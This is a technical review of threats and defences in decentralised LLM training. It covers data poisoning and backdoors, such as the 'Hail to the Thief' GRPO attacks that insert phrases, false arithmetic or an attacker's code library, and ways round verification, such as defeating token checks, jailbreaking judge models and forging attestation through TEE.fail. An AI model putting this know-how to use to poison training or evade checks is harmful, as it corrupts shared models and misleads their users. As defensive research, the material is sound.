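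The experiments included no defence, so we can only infer whether SENTINEL would detect the attack. Detection would be hard because the trigger need never appear in the training text, so the verifiers might never see the hidden behaviour. On ordinary text, the altered layers leave the loss unchanged. Their activations could still look abnormal, because a network can produce the same outputs by different internal routes, and a sudden change might cross a threshold. A slow change would give the moving average time to follow. If a stage had only one worker, the average would consist entirely of the attacker's own messages.

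Several honest workers at the same stage would make the attack harder. The attacker's altered weights would have to enter the shared model through the averaging of parameter updates, and the honest workers would keep that average closer to normal. Robust aggregation might limit the attack at this step, though subtle backdoors have passed through Krum. Dolatabadi and colleagues do not claim to stop such attacks and list backdoors among the remaining threats.

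Duplicated computation should do better against this attacker. A neighbour with an honest copy of the stage would compute the original layers' output, and the altered layers would give a different result even on harmless text. The neighbour would have to update its copy independently, because accepting new weights from the stage it is checking would copy the backdoor too. The difference in output would also have to exceed the tolerance for rounding to be detected. Occasional recomputation would take less computation, but an inspector that checked only selected steps could miss the ones in which the attacker altered its weights, unless it had followed every update in between.

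## Open networks for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Workers in an open network can help train a language model by reinforcement learning without exchanging gradients or activations. The model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring answers more likely. Writing the answers takes most of the computation, and workers can send them over ordinary internet connections because they are only text. In *INTELLECT-2*, Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter model partly on volunteers' machines and used about 4.5 times as much computation to write answers as to update the model.

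A malicious worker in such a network sends a harmful answer, and the honest workers compute the harmful gradient from it themselves. The message contains no gradients or activations for Krum or SENTINEL to compare.

### How GRPO learns from a group of answers

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, which form a group. A program gives each answer a reward, often 1 if the final result is correct and 0 if it isn't. GRPO then computes each answer's advantage, which shows how well it did relative to its group:

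advantage = (reward − mean reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

Suppose a prompt asks for the price of three pens at $4 each, and four answers get rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the advantages are 1, 1, −1 and −1. Training raises the probability of every token in the first two answers and lowers it for every token in the other two.

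Suppose the second answer reads "The moon is made of cheese. 3 × 4 = 12." The program checks only the 12 and gives the full reward. GRPO assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so it reinforces the sentence about the moon along with the multiplication. The unwanted sentence may even change the model more, because tokens that already had a high probability can gain little. A model training alone would rarely write that sentence and so would rarely be rewarded for it, but decentralised GRPO updates the model on other workers' answers as if it had written them.

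The poisoned answer's advantage also depends on the other answers in the group. If only the poisoned answer is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and its advantage rises to about 1.73. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group, not even the sentence about the moon. An attacker who shares a group with honest workers therefore has the most influence while those workers' models still get most questions wrong.

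### The "Hail to the Thief" attacks

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) describe what they believe are the first attacks on decentralised GRPO. They distinguish two ways of dividing the work. In horizontal training, all workers answer the same prompts, and each generates part of every group of answers. In vertical training, each worker chooses its own prompts and generates whole groups. In both cases, the workers share all the answers, score them locally and update their own models.

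The vertical arrangement gives an attacker more control, because the attacker can choose prompts that suit the attack and fill half of each group with gibberish. The poisoned half then gets an advantage of 1 however good the honest models become. If poisoned answers make up a share p of a group and all the others fail, the poisoned answers have a combined influence of √(p(1 − p)). This is greatest when p is one half, but a share of one fifth still gives 80% of the maximum.

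Most of the tests used four workers, one of them malicious, so the attacker supplied 25% of the answers. The models had 1.5 billion parameters and came from the Qwen2.5 family. They learned to solve school mathematics problems in words or by writing Python code. Each iteration used 32 prompts with 12 answers per prompt, and Blagoev and colleagues tried four attacks:

- Inserting the phrase "All hail to the thief" at the start of the reasoning. Almost all the honest models' answers contained it after about 40 iterations.
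- Teaching that 2 + 2 and 2 × 2 make 5. This succeeded about 90% of the time, and some of the failures were other errors, such as 2 + 2 = 3.
- Adding a code library that the attacker might own. More than half the honest models' programs came to use it.
- Submitting the longest correct answer out of 80 attempts, to make the finished model waste computation. The honest models' answers more than doubled in length.

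Most attacks took longer on models with 3 billion parameters, as the advantage formula would predict for models that solve more problems unaided. Lowering the attacker's share eventually stopped the inserted-phrase attack in the horizontal arrangement but hardly weakened the false-arithmetic attack in the vertical one. Hiding the correct results from workers didn't help either, because the attacker wrote several answers to each question and assumed that the most common result was correct.

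These behaviours need no trigger, so an organiser who read a few answers would notice the inserted phrase. The code library is a more serious threat because its owner could keep it harmless during training and change it after people had started using the model.

### Checking the answers

Blagoev and colleagues tested two defences. The first is for workers with identical models. A worker runs each answer it receives through its own model and checks that every token was among the 50 most likely at that point, since honest workers choose only from those 50. The check needs only one pass through the model per answer, so it takes fairly little compute.

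If the models differ, an unlikely answer may come from another model. The second defence therefore uses a separate language model with 14 billion parameters to judge each answer for errors and irrelevant material. The worker keeps the answer's reward if the judge accepts the answer and sets the reward to zero otherwise.

| Attack | Token check | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | Stopped it | Stopped it |
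| 2 + 2 = 5 | Did not stop it | Attack worked until about iteration 50, then faded |
| Attacker's code library | Stopped it | Stopped it |
| Needlessly long answers | Did not stop it | Did not stop it |

The token check misses the false sum, probably because "5" is a fairly likely token after "2 + 2 =". It can't detect the long answers because the agreed model wrote them.

In a separate test, Blagoev and colleagues measured how often different judges accepted poisoned answers and correct, human-written ones:

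| Judge | Inserted phrase accepted | False arithmetic accepted | Correct solutions accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
| 14 billion | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion, without written reasoning | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 32 billion | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The judge used in training stopped about 96% of the inserted phrases and 98% of the false arithmetic, but it also rejected a quarter of the good solutions. Blagoev and colleagues call this loss slight, which seems to understate it. The largest judge was worse at spotting the phrase than the 14-billion-parameter one, often because it didn't point out that the phrase was irrelevant. A judge can miss a few poisoned answers and still protect the training, because the ones it catches get a reward of 0 and GRPO then makes their tokens less likely. This may also be how the models unlearned the false arithmetic.

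Using the model being trained as its own judge failed completely. GRPO rewarded correct answers but not good judgements, and the models ended up approving everything.

None of the attacks was designed to get around a defence. An attacker who knew about the token check could look for a harmful sentence made only of permitted tokens, and 50 choices at each step would give many candidates. An attacker could also hide an instruction in the answer that makes the judge approve it, and could test such instructions privately if the judge is a public model. Blagoev and colleagues mention these "jailbreak" attacks but leave them to future work.

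Long answers need a different remedy, such as a length limit suited to the task. INTELLECT-2 does something similar by stating a target length in each prompt and reducing the reward by 0.0003 for every token above or below it, so an answer 1,000 tokens too long loses 0.3. Jaghouar and colleagues introduced this to let users control how long the model reasons, but it would also lower the reward for an attacker's needlessly long answers.

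### Proving which model a worker ran

An organiser who pays for answers must also detect workers who secretly use a smaller, cheaper model. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for this. A worker sends a small fingerprint of its activations with each answer. A validator, a machine that checks other machines' work, runs the same text through the agreed model and compares the result with the fingerprint. The worker has to write the answer one token at a time, but the validator already has the full text and can process all the tokens at once. According to Jaghouar and colleagues, checking can be up to 100 times faster than writing.

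TOPLOC makes a fingerprint from the 128 largest values in the final layer's activations, taking a new set every 32 tokens. Rounding differences between GPUs affect these values least, but would completely change an ordinary hash, making it useless as a fingerprint. The validator needs both the values and their positions, which TOPLOC stores compactly as a curve passing through them. Suppose the two largest values are 10 at position 3 and 18 at position 7. The line 2x + 4 passes through both points, so the worker sends only the numbers 2 and 4. The validator finds the largest values in its own calculation, and if they are also at positions 3 and 7, it uses the line to calculate the expected values, 10 and 18. With 128 points, the curve is a polynomial with 128 coefficients. The fingerprint is 258 bytes, compared with about 262,000 for the full activations of a model with 8 billion parameters.

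A computer stores each of these values as a scale, called the exponent, and a string of digits. The validator rejects a fingerprint if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ or if the digits are too far apart. In tests with the same model on different hardware and software, at most 28 exponents differed. At least 67 differed when the worker had secretly added an instruction to the prompt, and at least 125 differed when it had used a different model. TOPLOC therefore made no errors in these tests, but Ong and colleagues acknowledge that small changes to the prompt or slight fine-tuning would be much harder to detect.

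A worker can also get around TOPLOC by having a cheaper model write the answer, then running the finished text through the agreed model to obtain a valid fingerprint. TOPLOC alone shows that someone ran the text through the agreed model, not that the model wrote it.

### How INTELLECT-2 uses these checks

In Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 training run, anyone with suitable hardware could generate answers to mathematics and programming problems, while machines the company trusted checked the answers and updated the model.

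Its validators combined TOPLOC with checks on how the worker chose the tokens. When the agreed model writes a text, most of the tokens it chooses have a high probability. If a smaller model wrote the text, the agreed model gives many of the tokens a probability near zero, and the validator can detect this second cluster of probabilities. An answer must also reach the maximum length or end with a stop token that had a probability above 0.1, which discourages workers from stopping early to save effort. A formula based on the worker's address and the training step determines which problems the worker receives. This prevents workers from picking easy problems, and it would also stop an attacker from picking only problems that contain 2 + 2.

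The published checks require each reported reward to lie within set bounds, but they don't rescore the answer. Unless the trainer rescores it at another stage, a worker could apparently claim a reward of 1 for a wrong answer. Workers upload their results as data tables in a standard format, which avoids the danger of loading pickled objects from strangers.

All these checks verify how an output was computed, and a correctly computed output can still be harmful. The long answers in *Hail to the Thief* would pass TOPLOC and the token checks because they came from the agreed model, and the attacker only chose among 80 genuine answers. A worker that uses a cheaper model breaks the rules even if every answer is correct and harmless, but a judge reading only the text would have no grounds to reject those answers. Attestation from protected hardware has the same limit as TOPLOC, because it can prove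 which program ran but not that the output is safe.

Repeating the work exactly would come closest to combining the two kinds of proof. If every worker had to use a published random seed and software that gave identical results on all machines, a validator could reproduce the only permitted answer. A worker could then no longer insert a phrase or choose the longest of 80 attempts. Blagoev and colleagues recommend this approach but did not build it. It requires identical models, and the validator would lose much of TOPLOC's speed if it had to regenerate the whole answer. It also cannot help if the agreed model already has a backdoor.

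### Stakes and penalties

INTELLECT-2's validators check only a random sample of submissions. To deter cheating, the system removes a worker whose file fails the check and confiscates its stake, a deposit the worker risks by taking part. Confiscating a stake is called slashing.

If a validator catches a cheat with probability p, the stake is S and cheating saves the worker an amount c, then honesty pays as long as

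p × S > c

With a 10% chance of detection and a stake of $50, the expected loss is $5, which should deter someone who would save $2 on electricity by cheating. It wouldn't deter someone who valued a hidden backdoor at $1,000, who would treat the stake as part of the price of the attack. If no check can detect the backdoor, the expected loss is zero.

The validators must be honest too. Prime Intellect avoided this problem by running trusted validators itself. FLock, which Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) present in *Scaling Decentralized Learning with FLock*, is designed to work without a trusted operator. Organisations fine-tune a shared model on their own data, and validators score their submissions. Both the organisations and the validators deposit stakes. A blockchain, a shared record that is hard to alter, keeps the accounts and runs the programs that distribute rewards and penalties.

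Each model's final score is the average of the validators' scores, weighted by their stakes. A validator earns more if it has a larger stake and if its score is close to that average. Suppose two honest validators with stakes of 10 each give a poisoned model 2 points out of 10, while a dishonest one with a stake of 30 gives it 9. The final score is

(10 × 2 + 10 × 2 + 30 × 9) / 50 = 6.2

The dishonest validator is 2.8 points from the result and the honest ones are 4.2 points away, so the dishonest one earns the most for its accuracy. The rule therefore works only if honest validators hold most of the stake, since they can lose even when they outnumber dishonest ones, as in this example.

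Even an honest majority of validators may overlook a backdoor that leaves ordinary performance unchanged. If one validator discovered the trigger and gave the model a low score, the payment rule would penalise that validator for disagreeing with the others. *TDML*, an earlier blockchain design by Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024), has a similar weakness. Its servers test one another's models on a shared set of examples and average the best ones, but those examples are unlikely to contain an attacker's trigger.

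FLock's best-known result is a reduction of more than 68% in the success of an attack on finished models, which doesn't measure resistance to poisoning. Cheng and colleagues tried to make a model of 72 billion parameters answer harmful requests by adding specially chosen text. The attack succeeded 38.3% of the time on the original model and 12.1% of the time on the two best models trained with FLock. It succeeded 19.5% of the time on two of the other six, a reduction of about 49%. The comparison included models that each organisation trained separately, but not a model trained jointly without the blockchain, so it can't show what the stakes and validators contributed.

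In a separate experiment on poisoning, one of eight clients tried to plant a backdoor over 200 rounds. With three ordinary federated learning methods, the backdoor worked almost 90% of the time within 40 rounds, while with FLock its success rate stayed near zero. The result is promising, but none of the three methods was designed to resist attacks, and Cheng and colleagues don't explain how the validators recognised the poisoned updates. The experiment may show that the filter works, but it gives little evidence of whether real people would respond to the penalties, because the eight clients ran on one computing cluster and the attacker followed its instructions regardless of the penalties. Some of the researchers work for FLock's developer, and they label the paper as work in progress.

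### Neighbours that test each other's adapters

*Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning* (Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, September 2026) presents a defence that uses neither stakes nor a central server. In the paper's setting, organisations fine-tune a language model on private data with low-rank adaptation. Each sends its adapter, the small set of added weights, to a few neighbours, which average it with their own. They pass on the mixture in the next round, so a backdoor can spread to organisations that never had contact with the attacker.

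The main test had 16 participants with three neighbours each. One participant trained its adapter to refuse any request containing the word "BadMagic". Without a defence, the attacker's neighbours refused an average of between 48% and 63% of such requests by the end of training, depending on the model and dataset. In one setting, the worst-affected honest participant reached a refusal rate of 78%, although the attack had hardly any visible effect for the first twelve rounds.

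Robust aggregation is poorly suited to such a small neighbourhood. A participant has four adapters to compare, including its own, and Krum's proof requires at least five to tolerate a single attacker. The new defence, CHORUS, examines what each adapter does instead of comparing its weights with those of the others.

CHORUS first gives the adapter a prompt with a few worked examples, one of which contains an unusual word such as "Placid" and ends in a refusal. The prompt then makes a harmless request containing the same word. An adapter trained to refuse after one trigger tends to copy this pattern more readily than a clean adapter does, so the receiver doesn't need to know the attacker's real trigger. The receiver flags the adapter if it refuses more than 25% of the time. All participants that received the same adapter share their scores and reject it if more than half have flagged it.

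The second test looks for a refusal that the adapter has memorised. The receiver prompts the adapter to be helpful and collects phrases that recur in its answers. It then measures the gain, which is how much more likely each phrase becomes when the prompt includes it as an example. In one case, including the attacker's refusal made each of its tokens almost three times as likely for an honest adapter. The attacker's own adapter already gave the phrase a high probability, and the example did not increase it. CHORUS rejects an adapter if its gain is less than a tenth of the receiver's. In tests with one to three attackers, the highest ratio of an attacker's gain to the receiver's was 0.024, and the lowest for an honest participant was 0.110. The cut-off of 0.1 therefore separated the two groups, but the lowest honest ratio was only slightly above it.

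The two tests make different mistakes. On one model and dataset, the first caught 90.3% of the malicious adapters and the second 91.8%, while together they caught all of them. Biswas and colleagues report that, across two datasets and two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters, CHORUS detected every malicious adapter in every round and rejected at most 4.7% of the honest ones. The attacker's neighbours then refused no more than 2.2% of requests containing the trigger, about the same as if they had known the attacker's identity from the start. AlignIns, an existing defence adapted for comparison, rejected more than a third of the honest adapters and missed up to a quarter of the malicious ones.

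CHORUS adds 404 bytes to each exchange of about 80 megabytes, but training takes three to four times as long because participants must generate a lot of text for the tests. It also requires an honest majority in every neighbourhood, so a participant with three neighbours can tolerate at most one attacker among them. An attacker who registers several participants next to the same victim would break this assumption.

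The tests are designed to detect refusals. The first counts phrases such as "I cannot", so it would miss a backdoor that makes the model comply with dangerous requests, like the one planted from a single pipeline stage. The second might detect another fixed phrase, but there would be no recurring phrase to find if the backdoor's harmful answers varied from one request to the next.

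## Confidential computing for GPU training

Confidential computing protects a job while it runs by placing it in a trusted execution environment (TEE), a hardware-protected area whose contents the machine's owner should be unable to read or alter. TOPLOC, CHORUS and similar checks instead examine what a worker sends, because the other participants can't observe what happens on its machine. With a TEE, a company that rents GPUs could hide its data and weights from the cloud provider, and a stranger could prove that their worker was running the agreed program. A TEE is far faster than secret-sharing systems such as TrustDDL, but users have to trust the hardware and the companies that make it.

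### How a processor and a GPU protect a job

Cloud providers use a program called a hypervisor to divide a physical machine into several virtual ones, and the hypervisor can normally read all their memory. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP create confidential virtual machines, whose memory the processor encrypts with a key that the hypervisor never receives. The provider can still switch such a machine off, but should find only encrypted data in its memory.

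NVIDIA offers a confidential computing mode on its Hopper GPUs, such as the H100 and H200, and on its newer Blackwell GPUs, such as the B200 and B300. These GPUs don't encrypt their own memory. *CloakLM* (Jain, Go and Mahajan, 2026) explains that model weights are stored there unencrypted because decrypting them for every calculation would take too long. The GPU relies on access controls to keep other software out. Its memory is also in the same package as the chip, which makes it harder to tap than a CPU's separate memory modules.

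A GPU normally fetches data directly from the processor's memory, but it can't read the encrypted memory of a confidential virtual machine. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes the usual solution, a bounce buffer. The virtual machine encrypts the data with a key it shares with the GPU and puts the encrypted copy in unprotected memory. The GPU fetches and decrypts this copy, and results return by the same route. A newer standard, TDISP, lets the GPU access the protected memory directly over a hardware-encrypted link, but both the processor and the GPU have to support it.

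Encryption achieves little if the owner has altered the training program or substituted a fake GPU. Attestation is meant to reveal both. NVIDIA builds a secret key into each GPU, which runs only firmware that NVIDIA has signed. The GPU uses the key to sign a report of its firmware and configuration, and the processor produces a similar report on the software in the virtual machine. A remote customer checks both signatures, compares the reports with the expected values, and sends the keys that unlock the dataset and the weights only if everything matches. If the owner had added a line to the program to copy the weights, the processor's report would not match and the customer would withhold the keys.

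The customer must also be sure that its network connection leads to the machine it has just checked. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, reports that researchers at TU Dresden found a flaw in one method of linking the connection to the machine. Outsiders also have difficulty checking the rest of the design. NVIDIA's system is proprietary and very complex, so Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, had to reconstruct much of it before they could test it.

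### One exchange between two GPUs

Suppose two protected GPUs in one machine have gradients of (1, 4) and (3, 2). In a ring all-reduce, the first GPU sends its 1, and the second adds its 3 to get 4. Meanwhile, the second sends its 2, and the first adds its 4 to get 6. They then exchange these totals, so both have (4, 6), and divide by two to get the average, (2, 3).

The numbers travel over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct connection between GPUs. If the owner could tap that connection, the first GPU would have to encrypt its 1 and attach an authentication tag, a short code that reveals tampering. The second would have to check the tag and decrypt the number before adding it. Each GPU sends two messages and receives two, so it performs four cryptographic operations. With n GPUs, each performs

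4 × (n − 1)

operations per all-reduce, which is 12 for four GPUs and 28 for eight.

One training step usually needs many all-reduces. PyTorch collects gradients in buckets as the backward pass produces them and starts an all-reduce whenever a bucket is full, so the GPU can communicate while it computes the remaining gradients. This normally saves time, but every bucket needs its own encryption and tags. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training*, counted 142 all-reduces per step for GPT-2 XL, a language model with about 1.5 billion parameters. On four GPUs, this requires 1,704 cryptographic operations per GPU per step.

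### The 2025 estimate and later measurements

Lee and colleagues tested data-parallel training with two ResNet image networks, two BERT language models and two versions of GPT-2. With four GPUs, a protected training step took 8.68 times as long as an unprotected one on average, and 41.6 times as long for GPT-2 XL. That model was so large that each GPU could process only one example at a time, so the GPUs did little computation between exchanges but still had to send the full gradient.

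Larger buckets helped a great deal. For GPT-2 XL, raising the limit reduced the number of transfers from 145 to 9. Each transfer needed 1.6 times as much cryptographic work, so the total fell by about 90%. Protected training on four GPUs was then 3.03 times slower than unprotected training. (The published figures don't quite agree, since the reported 7.31-fold improvement would reduce 41.6 to 5.7.)

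These results are a poor guide to current hardware. NVIDIA had not yet released the software for this arrangement, so Lee and colleagues wrote their own GPU encryption programs and added them to ordinary training. When they compared these programs with the real protection on a single H100, training times differed by at most 16%. However, a single GPU doesn't exchange gradients with others, so the comparison couldn't test that exchange, which caused most of the slowdown.

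Two groups have since measured training with NVIDIA's own protection on eight-GPU machines. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, used B200s, which encrypt NVLink traffic. Verma and Drean (2026), in *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, tested B300s and H200s. They reported lost throughput, which the table converts to time.

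| Study | GPUs | Training job | Time compared with unprotected training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | Six models, default buckets | 8.68× on average, 41.6× at worst |
| Lee and colleagues | 4, emulated encryption | GPT-2 XL, larger buckets | 3.03× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit numbers | 1.13× |
| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | The same size of model, 8-bit numbers | 1.24× |
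| Asad and Grunseid | 8 B200 | 43-billion-parameter mixture of experts | 1.11× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, all weights | 1.27× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 B300 | Llama 3.3 70B, low-rank adaptation | 1.42× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, all weights | 1.22× |
| Verma and Drean | 8 H200 | Gemma 4 31B, low-rank adaptation | 1.48× |

Confidential computing adds a delay to each exchange between GPUs, so the number of exchanges still matters. Verma and Drean found that it added 10 to 15 microseconds to each small exchange between Blackwell GPUs and 9 to 13 microseconds between Hopper GPUs. Because the delays are similar even though Hopper leaves NVLink unencrypted, most of the delay probably comes from setting up each operation rather than from encryption. Large transfers on Blackwell kept 89% of their normal speed. At 15 microseconds each, GPT-2 XL's 142 all-reduces would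 add about 2 milliseconds to a step that lasted at least 200 milliseconds in the 2025 tests.

Commands from the processor are also slower. On the B300s, starting one operation took 26 microseconds instead of 7.4, and a training step can involve thousands of such commands. This helps explain why low-rank adaptation slows down more than full fine-tuning. Low-rank adaptation updates far fewer weights but needs much the same coordination, so the fixed delays take up a larger share of each step.

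Neither group repeated the 2025 experiment exactly. Asad and Grunseid divided the arithmetic within each layer among the GPUs, or gave the GPUs different parts of a mixture of experts, so their results don't directly measure data parallelism. Their summary gives a training overhead of 10 to 13%, which leaves out the 24% for 8-bit numbers. Verma and Drean ran each training test only once per mode. Both groups have a commercial interest in the technology, since Verma and Drean work for Tinfoil, which serves models from TEEs, and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Both still agree that protected training on one machine now takes perhaps 10 to 50% longer, rather than several times as long. NVIDIA's post *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* advertises 98% of normal performance, but that figure is for running finished models, and neither group's training results come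 close to it.

The H200 results also come with weaker protection. Hopper's mode for eight GPUs, called Protected PCIe, assumes that nobody can tap NVLink. An owner who tapped it could read the gradients as they passed between GPUs.

### The network between machines

Large training jobs need many machines, and their GPUs usually exchange data by remote direct memory access (RDMA). With RDMA, the network card transfers data directly between the memories of two machines, whereas in ordinary networking the processor handles each message and copies it between areas of memory. An extension called GPUDirect RDMA also lets the card read and write GPU memory, according to *The Life of a Token* (2026). Delays fall to a few microseconds, and speeds can exceed 100 gigabits per second.

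*Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* (2026) notes that RDMA has no built-in encryption. A machine that shares part of its memory gives its partner an access key, and its network card then carries out any valid request that includes the key. Anyone who can watch the traffic can read the key along with the data. ReDMArk, a 2021 study from ETH Zurich, showed that attackers could also forge RDMA messages and gain unauthorised access to memory, partly because some of the identifiers meant to protect connections were predictable. In a training cluster, a forged message could change a gradient in a worker's memory without involving that worker's processor, so ordinary monitoring software might miss it.

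Better keys would make forgery harder, but they wouldn't hide unencrypted data. Operators can keep the RDMA network separate from other users, though Jain and colleagues warn that another customer may be able to reach memory regions if the separation is badly configured. Operators can also encrypt the traffic. The common Ethernet version of RDMA travels in standard internet packets, so it can be protected with IPsec, a general encryption standard that some network cards run in hardware. *Securing High-Performance Data Transfers* proposes using programmable network switches to add encryption.

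Encryption in the network card or a switch protects against someone who taps the cable, but not against the machine's owner, because the data reach the card unencrypted. A confidential job has to encrypt data before they leave the TEE, so NVIDIA's confidential mode blocks GPUDirect RDMA. Asad and Grunseid describe the path a gradient takes instead, from the GPU through a bounce buffer to its CPU, across the network to the other CPU, and through another bounce buffer to the other GPU.

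On the test machine, traffic between the processor and a GPU reached only about 10 gigabytes per second, because a single processor core did the encryption for each GPU. The 800-megabyte gradient from the earlier examples would take 0.08 seconds to leave one GPU and another 0.08 to enter the next, although the two transfers could partly overlap. GPUDirect RDMA would avoid both copies. TDISP could restore this direct route if the network card and the GPU both supported it, but the tested hardware did not yet allow this.

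Neither 2026 study measured training across several machines, so the overheads they report can't be applied to a job like the 4,096-GPU Apertus run, where confidential computing would also slow communication between machines.

### Poisoned data and flawed programs

A TEE does not prevent a worker from training on poisoned data. In the four-worker example, the last worker sent a gradient of −14. If attestation forced that worker to run the agreed program, it could no longer make up the number. But it could change the answer given in its training example from 8 to 24, and the program would correctly compute 10 − 24 = −14. The attestation report would be valid, but the model would still move in the wrong direction.

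Attestation still restricts the attacker. The agreed program could reject answers above 10 or clip each update before sending it, and the worker could not skip these steps. This would enforce clipping under secure aggregation, and a Byzantine worker could attack only by poisoning its data.

Attestation also identifies a program without showing that it is safe. If a confidential virtual machine ran Ray with an open dashboard, a stranger could still submit a job, and their code would run inside the protected area with access to the decrypted data. Every machine that handles the secrets also needs protection because, as Jain and colleagues point out, a single unprotected machine would leave them exposed.

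### TEE.fail

In October 2025, *TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, disclosed an attack on the processor half of the system. The processor encrypts data before sending them to its memory modules, but those modules sit in sockets that the owner can reach. The attack uses an interposer, a device that fits between a module and its socket and records the traffic. An earlier estimate had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000, but the researchers built theirs for less than $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a soldering iron.

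The interposer can't decrypt the traffic, but an observer can still tell when a value reappears. This is because server processors support very large memories by using deterministic encryption, which scrambles the same data in the same way each time. Revealing these repeats is dangerous when the processor signs an attestation report, because the signing software looks up table entries in an order that depends on a secret number.

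Suppose the table has four entries, whose encrypted forms are Q7, M2, X9 and B5. If the software uses X9, then Q7, then B5, the observer learns that it looked up entries 3, 1 and 4, which reveals part of the secret number. Chuang and colleagues used this method to recover an Intel attestation key from a single signing operation. They also controlled the machine's operating system, so they could steer the relevant data to the module they were watching.

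The signing key came from a machine that Intel's attestation system rated as fully up to date. With it, the researchers could sign a false report for any computer, even one with no TEE running. They also presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own and ran GPU programs without protection while passing the checks. The customer relies on the processor's report to know that trustworthy software is presenting the GPU's report, so a forged processor report let the researchers misuse a genuine GPU report without breaking the GPU.

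A worker in an open training network could use the same method to read the weights, or to send made-up gradients with apparently valid proof that it had computed them. AMD's processors are vulnerable to related attacks. Intel has indicated that it can't change the memory encryption of existing processors with an update, so Chuang and colleagues expect the weakness to remain for some time.

### When the manufacturers' reply holds

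Neither manufacturer regards the attack as a failure of its product. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's threat model and that AMD plans no mitigation. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) maintains Intel's earlier position that such attacks are out of scope. Some research systems built on this hardware also exclude physical attacks. *PAL\*M* (2026), for example, which uses attestation to prove properties of language models, excludes both memory interposers and swapped GPUs from its threat model.

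The reply is reasonable when one operator runs the job in a guarded data centre. Most of the likely attackers there work remotely, whereas TEE.fail requires someone to install a device in the server. If the operator rents the machines, a TEE can keep out the provider's remote administrators and other customers. The operator still has to trust the provider to control who enters the building, so the TEE only partly protects against the provider.

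In a federation, the assurance that attestation provides depends on where the protected machine is. Ten hospitals could place their aggregator in a TEE at a reputable cloud company, where none of them would have physical access to the hardware. If each hospital instead attests its own server, it physically controls the machine whose attestation is meant to assure the others. Contracts and inspections may deter tampering, but most of the assurance then comes from them rather than from attestation.

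The reply fails in an open network, where the owner of the machine may be the attacker. The forum post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes WireTap, a similar attack on older Intel hardware that took less than 45 minutes. The researchers used a forged attestation to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on TEEs, and received a secret that its members share. They recommended that such networks stop accepting arbitrary machines as trusted members.

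*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that attestation doesn't normally show where a machine is. Several blockchain projects are therefore adding checks that a machine is in a known data centre, or accepting only listed processors. These checks would restore the physical security that Intel and AMD assume, but they would exclude volunteers with suitable machines at home.

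## Why complete defence frameworks are few

Surveys are the best available evidence on whether complete frameworks are scarce, because writing one requires searching far more of the literature than designing a single defence does. Dang and colleagues graded 15 earlier surveys, published between 2020 and 2026, on their coverage of several subjects. Eight gave substantial coverage to attacks and the matching defences, and two gave it to privacy and protected computation, but none covered both areas substantially. Only two treated threat models in depth.

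Allaart and colleagues found a similar division in 2024. Most of the surveys they compared dealt with one class of protection or one way of distributing the work. They left decentralised training out of the main part of their own survey because its defences were still at an early stage. The survey lists 16 encryption schemes for federated learning, at least five of which also use differential privacy. These combinations protect confidentiality in two ways but do not address poisoning. The list has a column for each scheme's "framework name", although most of the entries are single protocols.

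Survey authors have a reason to report gaps, because gaps justify a new survey. In the table where Dang and colleagues compare surveys, only their own gets full marks for every subject, and they chose the subjects. At least one grade is doubtful. They describe a 2020 work by Yang and colleagues as an early survey of federated learning, but the work they cite is an overview of learning under Byzantine attack, which probably deserved a higher mark for attacks and defences.

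A larger problem is that they describe 14 of the 15 as surveys of federated learning, while the other concentrates on speed and infrastructure. The table is therefore reasonable evidence that researchers seldom study robustness and privacy together in federated learning. It is much weaker evidence about pipelines or data-centre clusters, which these surveys hardly cover, and it can't include systems that companies have kept private.

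### A separate defence for each kind of training

Lu and colleagues argue that defences from federated learning don't fit pipelines. Pipeline defences don't fit federated learning either, because SENTINEL compares activations and the gradients returned for them, while Krum compares updates. A job that averages gradients across several pipelines needs protection for updates, activations and returned gradients, but different research groups have usually designed these defences under different assumptions about the attacker.

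No single algorithm protects every kind of training, but a framework can combine several. Access control, encryption and attestation work in much the same way however a training job divides the model. Dolatabadi and colleagues ran SENTINEL together with Krum, so defences for different kinds of message can at least run in the same system.

### Conflicting goals and their costs

Dang and colleagues emphasise that defences can weaken one another, as secure aggregation and filtering do. The clipping and noise of differential privacy can also make a weak attack harder to distinguish from ordinary variation. Strict filtering may reject honest clients whose data are unusual.

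Software for federated learning reflects this division. *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compares 14 platforms and simulators from companies and universities. All 14 offer some form of privacy protection, but 11 list no defence against poisoning. Only two, IBM FL and Flower, list both secure aggregation and Krum, but an operator couldn't simply switch on the ordinary versions of both together.

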